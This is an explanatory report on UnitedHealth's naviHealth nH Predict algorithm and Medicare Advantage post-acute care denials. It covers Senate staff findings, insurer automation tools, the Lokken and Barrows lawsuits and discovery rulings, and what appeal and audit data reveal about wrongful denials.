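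A careful doctor could still correct this, but naviHealth's doctors apparently did not always do so. In 2021, employees in at least two states complained that medical reviewers were ending care for seriously ill patients when case managers wanted it to continue. Two of the patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

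naviHealth said it was not aware of these complaints and that it trains reviewers to read every document in a case. The supervisor's remark concerned a single doctor, so it can't show how most of them worked. It does suggest that a case manager who resisted the prediction could be overruled by someone who had not read why.

naviHealth also controlled which requests reached a doctor in the first place, much as former employees say EviCore did with its "dial". Until November 2023, internal rules barred front-line staff from approving skilled nursing care for most people who already lived in nursing homes. They also had to pass on requests from people with wounds or with dementia that limited their therapy. A current and a former employee said the doctors nearly always refused requests from nursing home residents.

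The company disputed that and said these complex cases needed a physician's expertise, but it also said it did not know its own denial rates. It dropped the rules after what it called a standard review, and said the decision had nothing to do with federal scrutiny.

### UnitedHealth's defense

UnitedHealth has consistently said that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and that doctors make every denial using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. It also said denials did not depend on "a performance goal tied to any single quality metric".

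UnitedHealth Group said in its February 2026 court filing that naviHealth had 122 medical directors and about 2,000 case managers, roughly 1,500 of whom worked on stays already in progress. New medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks. Case managers use nH Predict to help choose when to review a patient's need for care, though the company says they ultimately use their clinical judgment to set the schedule. It also says that medical directors decide each case individually and do not rely on the tool.

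The filing also confirms part of STAT's reporting. It states that case managers have not used nH Predict in any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they used it before then. Two employees had told STAT that naviHealth used the algorithm to screen requests for nursing care until the summer of 2023. When STAT asked about this at the time, the company said only that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

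The prediction can influence denials even when doctors apply Medicare's criteria honestly, because it affects when they have to decide. If each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending a patient's coverage, a patient who has four reviews faces a risk of about 34%. Scheduling reviews around an early discharge date could therefore lead to more reviews, and so more wrong denials, even if no doctor ever saw the date.

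There are good reasons to want shorter stays. Nursing homes have a long history of keeping patients longer than necessary, and most people would rather be at home, where the risk of infection is lower. One former case manager supported the algorithm for that reason, and several others found it useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need. They objected when managers turned its estimate into a deadline.

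Shorter stays also save insurers a lot of money. STAT estimated that naviHealth saved UnitedHealth several hundred million dollars a year, and naviHealth advertised that it would "reduce unnecessary post-acute care spend". UnitedHealth declined to tell STAT how much it saved.

### The Senate staff report

In May 2023 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna, for records on prior authorization. Together the three covered nearly 60% of people in Medicare Advantage. The majority staff's report, *Refusal of Recovery* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024), appeared in October 2024. It draws on more than 280,000 pages of company documents and takes its denial rates from the companies' own data. Axios (2024) described the report as part of a pattern of Democratic scrutiny of Medicare Advantage.

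The table shows the share of admission requests that each insurer initially denied from 2019 to 2022 for three kinds of facility. Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy, inpatient rehabilitation facilities offer more intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals treat people who remain critically ill for a long time. The combined rates for Humana and CVS are calculated from the number of requests and the denial rate for each type of facility.

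| Insurer | Skilled nursing, 2019 → 2022 | Inpatient rehabilitation, 2019 → 2022 | Long-term acute care, 2019 → 2022 | All three, 2019 → 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% → 12.6% | 43.6% → 71.4% | 53.7% → 83.7% | 8.7% → 22.7% |
| Humana | 7.1% → 6.3% | 55.4% → 51.3% | 57.3% → 61.4% | 20.7% → 24.6% |
| CVS | 18.8% → 19.7% | 39.3% → 48.1% | 61.7% → 72.5% | 24.1% → 25.9% |

UnitedHealthcare's combined denial rate for care after hospital rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 10.9%, 16.3% and then 22.7%, and the number of denials grew from about 22,000 to about 75,000 a year. The staff call this a 172% increase in the rate, but their percentages work out to 161%. Over the same period, the company's denial rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%. Insurers have to report only this overall rate, which didn't reveal the increase in denials of care after hospital.

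Humana's combined denial rate rose even though it denied a smaller share of requests for both nursing and rehabilitation facilities in 2022 than in 2019. It received fewer requests for nursing facilities, which it usually approved, and more for the other two types of facility, which it often refused. CVS's combined denial rate was fairly stable, but the number of requests CVS reviewed rose by 57.5%, while its enrollment grew by about 40%.

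### Automation, review time and denials

UnitedHealthcare's documents describe two tools that a company committee considered in spring 2021. The first, the "HCE Auto Authorization Model", sorted requests into those that software could approve and those that needed human review. According to the minutes, early tests produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate". The minutes attribute the extra denials to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model in May.

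The second tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, pointed reviewers to important evidence in the patient's file. In testing, it cut six to ten minutes from the average review. When committee members asked about bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse was responsible for checking that the evidence was acceptable. The meeting minutes describe the tool as "never a valid source to justify approval or denial of a case".

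Faster reviews and more denials might mean that the software helped reviewers find relevant facts, or that it drew their attention to reasons for refusal and left them less time to find reasons for approval. An independent check of the additional denials could have distinguished between these explanations, but the quoted minutes describe only the company's own validation. The quoted passages also don't show that either tool handled post-acute requests.

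According to CVS documents, the company tested a model in 2019 that would automatically approve some inpatient admissions for its Medicare Advantage members. It counted an approval as a "mistake" when its own staff would have denied the request. The mistake rate was 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions and 5.2% for post-acute care.

A version tuned to maximize savings gained about $3.6 million in the test, while one tuned to maximize approvals lost more than $400,000. This method treats every past denial as correct, so if a reviewer had wrongly refused a patient, a model's approval of the same request would count as an error.

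By 2022 CVS had shelved a plan to require prior authorization less often, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". An October 2022 presentation estimated that automatic approvals of inpatient admissions could save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs company-wide. It put the savings from denying such admissions at $2.5 billion.

The staff found no evidence of how far predictive software had contributed to Humana's denials, and they focused on training. More than 120 reviewers attended each of two sessions on long-term acute care hospitals in November and December 2021, compared with seven at each of two sessions in 2020. The December presentation described these hospitals as a "high cost intervention", and the correct answer to both sample cases was to deny admission. Humana's denial rate for these hospitals then rose from 49.5% in 2021 to 61.4% in 2022. Part of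 the rise was a return to normal, because Humana had relaxed its requirements during the pandemic, but the 2022 rate was still about 7% higher than in 2019.

### What caused the denials

The Senate data cannot show whether the 1% target led to wrong denials, because the rates cover requests to enter a facility and the target concerned length of stay. They also don't show whether nH Predict caused the increase in UnitedHealthcare's denial rates. The subcommittee's staff point out that 2022 was the first full year naviHealth managed nursing facility admissions for the insurer, but the denial rate for those facilities had already nearly tripled in 2020, from 1.4% to 4.1%. UnitedHealth says naviHealth began some work for its plans in July 2019, so the handover may have happened in stages.

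UnitedHealthcare issued about 52,000 more denials in 2022 than in 2019, and about 40% of the increase came from rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals. UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either type of facility. If so, something else must explain that part of the increase, such as stricter criteria or the routing rules that STAT described. naviHealth also managed admissions to these facilities, so its other practices could still be the cause.

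Humana's record is another reason for doubt. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, but its denial rate for nursing facilities was lower in 2022 than in 2019, and half of UnitedHealthcare's. The effect of hiring naviHealth evidently depended on the insurer, or on which decisions the insurer delegated to it.

Healthier patients are an unlikely explanation, because the staff found no sign that the need for post-acute care among people in Medicare Advantage fell during these years. The staff said they could not separate the effect of software from that of human choices, but called the data troubling either way. They recommended that CMS collect denial rates for each type of care and audit insurers whose rates jump. They also wanted insurers to adopt rules to keep predictions from influencing reviewers.

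All three companies told the subcommittee that their automation could only approve requests and that physicians made the final decision on any medical denial. Their more specific objections appear mostly in the footnotes. The staff quoted a January 2022 presentation in which a case manager "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement after the hospital. UnitedHealthcare replied that the presentation was wrong if it suggested that the algorithm decided admissions.

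The staff also noted that requests to UnitedHealthcare for home health care had more than quadrupled in naviHealth's first full year, which raised the concern that the insurer was steering people away from nursing facilities. UnitedHealthcare said the growth was unrelated to nursing facility denials. It had started to require approval for some home services that previously didn't need it, and Medicare had shortened the standard payment period from 60 days to 30. These changes could account for much of the increase, and the staff had no data on how many home care patients had first been denied a nursing facility.

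CVS said it did not use its 2019 approval model until May 2023, and then only for nursing facilities. Its reviewers could see recommendations from some of its other tools, but CVS said it did not direct them to read those recommendations or base decisions on them. CVS also said that in 2023 it had ended Post-Acute Analytics, an AI program for reducing spending on nursing facilities. In 2021 it had projected the program would save $77.3 million over three years.

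Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee at the time, has continued to press the three insurers. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from his office, announced new requests for records that he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley made after federal inspectors reported on denials of post-acute care.

### A new name for naviHealth

In October 2023 UnitedHealth was dropping the naviHealth brand, according to STAT's *UnitedHealth discontinues a controversial brand amid scrutiny of algorithmic care denials* (2023). The business became Home & Community Care on January 1, 2024. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, which used its services, told doctors and hospitals in *NaviHealth to change its name to Home & Community Care* (2023) that only the name was changing and that the company would keep managing prior authorization for post-acute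 care. UnitedHealth's lawyers still use the old name, and it appears in *We work with you to provide quality patient care*, an undated page from the company's health services division, Optum, which offers "naviHealth Post-acute Care Solutions".

In April 2025, UnitedHealthcare stopped requiring prior authorization or mid-care reviews for home health services that the unit managed in more than 30 states, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). The change did not cover nursing facility stays, where the length-of-stay targets applied.

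nH Predict itself was still in use in February 2026, when UnitedHealth Group described in the present tense how case managers used it to plan discharges and schedule reviews. It is unclear whether they still have a 1% target. The company objected to giving the *Lokken* plaintiffs employees' pay and disciplinary records, which could show how naviHealth treated people who missed it. In March a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over some of the material that the plaintiffs wanted, and later extended the deadline to April 29, according to Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The company said that one request, which involved identifying hundreds of people and finding related employment records, was still in progress.

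## The lawsuits over nH Predict

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action, began in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota on November 14, 2023. The court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) lists nine plaintiffs, who belong to UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans or represent a member's estate or family trust. They say the company used nH Predict to deny them post-acute care, and that some patients got worse or died as a result. By August 2026, only Glennette Kell and Darlene Buckner were still suing in their own names.

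The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) gives the length of each patient's care. UnitedHealth allegedly stopped covering Gene Lokken after about 19 days, Kell after 14 and Buckner after eight. Frank Perry had four stays, and the denials came after 10 to 19 days. William Hull allegedly got no post-acute coverage at all. Judging what part the tool played would require comparing these numbers with the stay it predicted for each patient.

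UnitedHealth Group disputes some of the details. It says naviHealth's records show that it approved a rehabilitation request that Perry says it denied. It also points out that, according to the complaint itself, Hull spent three weeks in inpatient rehabilitation.

### Who the policy says will decide

The plaintiffs rely mainly on a sentence in UnitedHealthcare's "evidence of coverage", the document that sets out a member's benefits. It says the company's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict made those decisions instead, without regard to individual circumstances, and that employees who departed from its output risked discipline or dismissal. They also say UnitedHealth broke a promise to explain in writing all the reasons for a denial.

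UnitedHealthcare called these "unfounded allegations" and said that medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In its 2025 ruling, the court wrote that the company denies "any use of nH Predict", citing a footnote in one of the company's briefs. That summary is probably too broad, because UnitedHealth has since described in detail how its care coordinators use the tool.

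The promise is looser than the one in the Cigna plans, which say a medical director will decide whether care is medically necessary. A nurse or therapist working as a care coordinator presumably counts as clinical services staff. It is less clear whether clinicians "make" a decision when they follow a prediction because their jobs depend on it. Judge John Tunheim did not need to settle this, since at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

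### Suing before the appeals are finished

Medicare patients normally have to complete the program's appeals, or "exhaust administrative remedies", before suing. For these patients, an independent quality improvement organization hears the first appeal and then reconsiders its own decision. The case can then go to a judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the plaintiffs had completed all four levels.

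The plaintiffs argued that they were challenging the way UnitedHealth made decisions, not the decisions themselves. Tunheim held that they still had to exhaust their appeals, because their complaints all arose from a denial of benefits. But a court can excuse patients from this requirement. It considers whether the lawsuit is separate from the claim for benefits, whether waiting would cause harm that a later payment could not repair, and whether further appeals would be futile.

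Tunheim found that the lawsuit was not separate from the benefits claims, but he excused the plaintiffs on the other two grounds. Patients whose coverage ends during treatment often have to pay for care themselves or go without it, and some who went without allegedly deteriorated or died, which back payment would not undo.

The finding of futility depends on two allegations. The first is that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins an appeal, as Gloria Bent says happened to her husband. The second is that the company pays the few claims that get close to the end of the process so that none reaches a court. An insurer might also pay late in an appeal because it expects to lose, so the plaintiffs will need evidence of a deliberate practice.

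This part of the ruling could be overturned on appeal. Tunheim found that the patients met only two of the three conditions, and the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Minnesota, has not settled whether patients must meet all three.

### Why the contract claims survived

Congress provided that the federal standards for Medicare Advantage "shall supersede any State law or regulation", except for state laws on licensing and insurers' solvency. Until Congress changed the provision in 2003, it displaced only state laws inconsistent with the federal standards. Tunheim followed an Eighth Circuit decision under which a state-law claim fails if it regulates the same subject as a federal Medicare standard or frustrates that standard's purpose.

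The plaintiffs argued that the provision covers only statutes and regulations, not common law, which judges develop through their decisions. They relied on a Supreme Court ruling about a boat-safety law. Tunheim pointed out that the boat-safety law refers to "a law or regulation" and separately preserves common-law claims, while the Medicare provision uses the word "any" and has no such exception.

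Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims. Three relied on Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes that essentially require insurers to evaluate claims promptly and by reasonable standards, but Medicare's rules already cover how plans decide and how quickly. The plaintiffs replied that states may fill in the details of general federal rules. Tunheim answered that the federal rule is fairly specific, since it requires plans to consider a patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. He also doubted that the state laws would add any detail.

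The insurance bad faith claim failed because a court would have to judge whether the denials and the use of nH Predict to make them were reasonable. The unjust enrichment claim was that UnitedHealth kept money it owed for care, so a court would have to decide what Medicare covers.

The two remaining claims are breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, which bars each side from depriving the other of what the contract promised. Tunheim wrote that deciding them requires a court to determine only whether UnitedHealth "complied with its own written documents".

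A federal rule already requires a physician or other suitable professional to review these denials, but most of the patients' claims fail because federal rules govern coverage decisions. The patients can continue because UnitedHealthcare promised similar review in its own paperwork. UnitedHealthcare could presumably protect itself by removing the promise, as Cigna could with its plans. But Cigna also faces a claim based on California's clinician requirement, which survived because ERISA makes an exception for state insurance laws, one much broader than Medicare's exceptions.

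The law firm DLA Piper (2025) concluded that the ruling makes similar suits by patients and governments possible, provided they challenge only whether an insurer's use of AI matches its contract. Claims about marketing have been less successful. Hilton reports in *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors* that the Ninth Circuit held that federal law displaced claims under three California consumer laws over how UnitedHealthcare sells its Medicare Advantage plans. That ruling is consistent with Tunheim's treatment of state statutes, but it doesn't test the contract theory.

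UnitedHealth asked for permission to seek reconsideration, arguing that even the contract claims would lead the court into Medicare's rules. Tunheim refused in June 2025 but clarified that those claims cover only breaches of the evidence of coverage.

### The attempt to narrow the evidence

In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked to divide discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, into two stages. The first would cover whether the company had used nH Predict in place of medical directors to deny the named plaintiffs' care in nursing facilities. UnitedHealth would then ask for judgment in its favor before the second stage began.

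Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected UnitedHealth's proposal to proceed in stages at a hearing on September 4, and confirmed the decision four days later in an *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025). Elkins considered the legal and factual issues too entangled to separate. UnitedHealth has since said it never meant to limit the first stage to the named plaintiffs, though the passage of its proposal that Elkins later quoted mentions only their care.

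Under the two-stage plan, the plaintiffs might have lost before learning how naviHealth designed the tool or set targets for its staff. A patient's file would probably show a doctor's name on the denial, which nobody disputes, but it is unlikely to contain information about the tool's design or the staff targets.

The plaintiffs returned to court in January 2026, saying UnitedHealth was still withholding most of what they wanted. The company replied that it had produced more than 5,500 documents, nearly 55,000 pages in all, and called the remaining requests a "fishing expedition". It said it did not oppose discovery about how naviHealth used nH Predict or whether naviHealth relied on the tool for denials. But it argued that the care coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because only medical directors can deny care. STAT's reporting on the pressure coordinators faced is a good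 reason to think the targets matter.

### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

On March 9, 2026, Elkins granted each of the seven categories of request at least in part (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must provide | Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Procedures for nursing facility claims and documents discussing nH Predict, from 2017 on | Documents on general standards of medical practice; policies for rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals |
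| Development of nH Predict | Documents on its design, goals, approval and use; names of the people who developed it | Data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on buying it to handle post-acute claims, and on expected savings | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Documents on government inquiries into nH Predict or other AI used for post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
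| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and disciplinary documents for care coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations, from November 2017 on | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| AI Review Board | Documents on the board's oversight of nH Predict; names of its members | Nothing |
| People involved in denials | Names and contact details of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members; names of everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | Names of staff for the whole proposed class |

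UnitedHealth had objected to providing anything from before July 2019, when naviHealth started working for its plans. Judge Elkins replied that the plaintiffs needed the older records to see how training, incentives and denials changed once the company began using the tool. Elkins also cited the Senate staff's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care had more than doubled.

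That denial rate combines nursing facilities with rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals. Elkins excluded policies for the last two because a naviHealth executive had sworn that the company does not use nH Predict there, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. The exclusion makes sense for a case about one tool, but it means the plaintiffs may never learn what caused a large part of the increase.

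Elkins saw no connection between the source code and a promise about who makes decisions. The plaintiffs can investigate how employees used a prediction without knowing how the software calculated it. But their experts cannot rerun the model to check its accuracy without the code and data. The plaintiffs' figure of more than 90% comes from reversals on appeal, so it is not an error rate.

The order on staff records may yield less evidence than expected. UnitedHealth estimated that collecting personnel files for its 2,300 current clinicians would take at least 2,300 hours, or a little over one employee's working year. It also said the files leave out managers' notes and often record a dismissal only by a general code such as "involuntary". Documents about targets and bonuses could therefore be more useful than the files of dismissed employees.

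The limit of 300 members is a compromise, since UnitedHealth had said that a full list would include thousands of current and former employees. The order does not specify how to choose the 300, but if the parties choose them at random, they could estimate how often something happened across the class to within about six percentage points.

Even if a good sample showed that most denials came within a day or two of the predicted discharge date, that would fit both the plaintiffs' account and UnitedHealth's, because coordinators use the tool to help schedule reviews and a denial can only follow a review. It would be more useful to know whether doctors saw the prediction, and how often they approved more days after a coordinator referred a case to them.

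### What naviHealth's executive swore to

UnitedHealth supported its objections with a sworn statement from Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations. Druga said that from 2019 until May 2023, the clinicians who reviewed requests for admission to nursing facilities ran an nH Predict report when they referred a case to a medical director. Only a medical director could refuse admission, so the procedure called for a report in every case that might end in a medical-necessity denial. Druga did not say whether the medical directors read the reports.

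The company's lawyers wrote that medical directors "have never relied on nH Predict" to deny admission, and cited Druga. The paragraph they cite does not say this. Druga says elsewhere, in the present tense, that naviHealth "does not use" the tool or its reports to deny care. The lawyers may also be right about the past, but Druga's statement supports their claim less than the brief suggests. A naviHealth doctor did cite a prediction when arguing against further coverage for Frances Walter in 2019, though Walter belonged to another insurer's plan.

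### Damages and the amended answer

A patient who proves that UnitedHealth broke its promise about who makes coverage decisions must still show how much they lost as a result. One possible measure is how much members overpaid for a plan that lacked the individual review they were promised. But UnitedHealth says many of its Medicare Advantage members pay no premium.

Each year, a Medicare Advantage insurer submits a bid to CMS estimating what it will cost to cover its members. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers also put forward the theory, in a call on April 30, 2026, that the company misstated how much care members would use and so won approval for rates that were too high.

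UnitedHealth denies this and wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine in its defense. The doctrine bars damages based on the difference between the rate a regulator approved and the rate it might have approved otherwise, even if the company committed fraud. If CMS approved $1,000 a month for a member and the plaintiffs said an honest bid would have produced $950, they could not recover the $50 difference.

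The plaintiffs opposed adding the defense, but Elkins allowed it after a hearing on September 1, 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). UnitedHealth had a week to file its amended answer. The decision lets the company argue that the doctrine applies but does not settle whether it does. Even if the doctrine applies, it would not necessarily block damages that the plaintiffs calculate another way.

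Elkins also gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to submit their expert evidence and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines by September 14. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, had given the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask for class certification and required the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. It is unclear whether those dates still hold.

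### What the public will be able to see

The March order requires UnitedHealth to give documents to the plaintiffs, not to publish them. The company originally had 21 days but obtained an extension to April 29. Hilton quotes it as citing "challenges in collection, particularly for records going back nearly nine years". On May 4, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave it more time in its *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). As of August 10, neither side had questioned any witnesses under oath.

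Evidence from discovery usually becomes public only when someone files it with the court or presents it at trial, and the parties can still ask to keep parts of it confidential. The public copy of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2024) is marked "REDACTED". Outsiders will probably get their next good chance to learn how reviewers used nH Predict when the plaintiffs request class certification, because the plaintiffs will have to show that UnitedHealth treated members in a common way. If the parties settle first, as Aetna and Gillen Washington did, most of the documents could stay private.

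### Barrows v. Humana

Humana also hired naviHealth, and members of its Medicare Advantage plans sued over nH Predict in federal court in Kentucky in December 2023. Their allegations closely resemble those in *Lokken*. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, says Humana denied the same care seven times within 30 days, each time after a successful appeal and with no new facts to justify the new denial. She says five more denials followed a later hospital stay. Humana told Senate staff that physicians make the final decision on every medical denial.

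In its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (August 2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky follows Tunheim on the contract claims but lets more of the case continue.

| Claim | *Lokken* | *Barrows* |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | Continues |
| Implied duty of good faith | Continues | Continues |
| Unjust enrichment | Displaced by Medicare law | Continues |
| Fraud | Not among the claims in the ruling | Continues |
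| Insurance bad faith | Displaced | Displaced, as the plaintiffs conceded |
| State insurance and competition statutes | Displaced | Displaced; the plaintiffs conceded two of three |

The courts reached different results on unjust enrichment because the plaintiffs described their losses differently. In *Lokken*, they accused the insurer of keeping money it owed for medical care. In *Barrows*, they say they paid premiums for individual review and did not get it, a claim a court can assess by reading the contract. The Kentucky court wrote in one sentence that Medicare law displaces this claim, but its reasoning and final order both allow it.

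The Kentucky court applied the same distinction to unfinished appeals. It held that most of the claims did not require exhaustion, because the plaintiffs could prove them without showing that any denial was wrong. Where exhaustion was required, the court excused the plaintiffs from it for much the same reasons as Tunheim.

Humana had argued that its evidence of coverage was not a contract, but the court accepted the document's description of itself as "part of our contract with you". Humana also argued that CMS already polices misleading statements to members. The court answered that CMS would never review Humana's conduct, because no member would complete the appeals process. That answer seems weak, since CMS can investigate an insurer without waiting for a member's appeal. This objection may be most serious for the fraud claim, which accuses Humana of failing to tell people about the algorithm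 when they enrolled.

The *Barrows* contract claims cover everyone who bought a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, including people who never needed post-acute care, while the surviving *Lokken* claims cover only members who lost benefits because of nH Predict. The *Barrows* plaintiffs may therefore not have to identify which denials the tool caused, but each member's loss could be small, and those who paid no premium may struggle to show any loss.

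The parties in *Barrows* have also fought less over documents, at least recently. By July 2026 they had agreed on document production, and the plaintiffs had consented to Humana adding a defense to its answer. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gave the plaintiffs until October 15 to submit expert reports on class certification, one day after the deadline in *Lokken*.

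## What appeals and audits show about wrong denials

The plaintiffs in *Lokken* and *Barrows* can pursue their contract claims without first proving that any denial was wrong, so the lawsuits may never show how often insurers refuse care they should cover. Most of the public evidence on that question comes from appeals and from audits, in which outside reviewers re-examine a sample of denials. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse about 80% of the prior authorization denials that patients appeal, but when federal reviewers sampled prior authorization denials, whether or not they had been appealed, they judged about 13% to be wrong.

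### How often patients appeal and win

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%), according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, and the overturn rate has been above 80% every year since 2019.

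Patients do much worse in the plans that individuals buy on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 19% of in-network claims in 2024, or about 85 million. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these denials, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials that were appealed.

Part of the gap comes from which denials are counted. The marketplace data covers bills for care already given, and only 5% of the reasons insurers recorded for denying in-network claims were about medical necessity. Administrative problems, such as duplicate or late claims, made up 25%, and excluded services made up 13%. An appeal is unlikely to succeed if the plan really excludes the service. The data also leaves out claims that a doctor's office corrected and resubmitted successfully, which probably involved some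 of the easiest mistakes to fix.

Neither set of figures covers employer plans, the setting for much of the PxDx dispute. The Affordable Care Act requires most of these plans to report denials, but KFF notes that the government has so far collected the data only from HealthCare.gov plans. The closest thing to a public appeal rate for PxDx is Cigna's estimate that 5% of patients would appeal.

The data are better for post-acute care. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services, collected records from June 2024 on requests to enter three types of facility. According to PALTmed (2026), an association for post-acute and long-term care clinicians, the data came from 19 companies with about 86% of Medicare Advantage members. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and its companion,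 *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, report the overturn rates. The last column of the table is the share appealed multiplied by the overturn rate.

| Type of denial | Share appealed | Overturn rate | Share of all denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |
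| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Insurers reversed 17% of all nursing facility denials and 13% of all long-term hospital denials, which is not a large difference. Among denials that were appealed, they overturned a far larger share for nursing facility care than for hospital care. But people appealed the hospital denials twice as often, perhaps including more cases they were likely to lose.

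### The alleged 90% error rate

The *Lokken* plaintiffs say that nH Predict has an error rate of more than 90%, because patients who appeal its denials win more than 90% of the time. The complaints also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If so, the success rate on appeal is very weak evidence of how often the denials were wrong.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials and 0.2% of the patients appeal. That is two appeals, and at a 90% overturn rate the insurer reverses 1.8 of them on average. Nobody has re-examined the other 998 denials, so the error rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.18%, if the 998 were all correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong. Claiming an overall error rate of 90% requires assuming that about 898 of the 998 were wrong too.

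More cases would not solve this. A million denials would produce 2,000 appeals, enough to calculate the overturn rate precisely, but the other 998,000 would still be unexamined.

The 0.2% appeal rate is also doubtful for Medicare Advantage. It may come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, which covers a different kind of insurance and reports that HealthCare.gov customers appealed less than 0.2% of denied in-network claims. KFF found an appeal rate of 11.5% for Medicare Advantage in 2024. At that rate, the same 1,000 denials would lead to 115 appeals and about 104 reversals. The error rate could then be anywhere from 10% to 99%, still too wide a range to be very useful. The 11.5% is also an imperfect substitute, because it covers prior authorization, while many of the disputed nH Predict denials cut short a stay in progress.

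"Error rate" is a confusing term here. nH Predict estimates a number of days, so its error is the difference between that estimate and the time the patient turns out to need. The estimate could be several days off without leading to a denial if a case manager extended the stay, and a doctor could wrongly end coverage for a patient whose estimate was accurate. Measuring the tool's accuracy would require comparing its predictions with how long patients needed care, not with the length of stays that the insurer cut short.

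### Why patients win

An appeal takes time and effort, so patients and doctors are more likely to file one when the care is expensive or their evidence is strong. Suppose 100 of an insurer's 1,000 denials are wrong, and people appeal 40 of the wrong ones and 10 of the correct ones. If the insurer decides every appeal correctly, it overturns 80% of the appealed denials, even though only 10% of all its denials were wrong.

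Selection can also work the other way, because someone who is very ill or has no family to help may not appeal even a plainly wrong denial. Dolores Millam had a daughter to pursue her appeals, but many nursing home patients have nobody to do that. The unappealed denials could include some of the worst mistakes, and appeal data can't show how many.

A denial reversed on appeal may still have been reasonable given the information the first reviewer had. As KFF points out, the doctor's office may have left out a test result and then sent it with the appeal.

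A denial can have been wrong from the start even if the insurer reverses it after receiving new documents. In one case HHS OIG examined, an insurer refused a CT scan for a patient with endometrial cancer. It approved the scan five weeks later, after the doctor appealed and sent more information. A panel of physicians found that the original request had already contained enough information to justify the scan.

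Insurers may also reverse denials for practical reasons. If a Medicare Advantage plan rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's star rating, the government's public quality score. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to reverse the appealed denials itself. This would produce a high overturn rate whether or not the original denials were correct. The insurer would also profit from the people who don't appeal, as it can with bulk denials of small claims.

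### naviHealth's 97% overturn rate

The plaintiffs' 90% figure is believable as an overturn rate. HHS OIG found that insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth nursing facility denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing facility denials appealed to it, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

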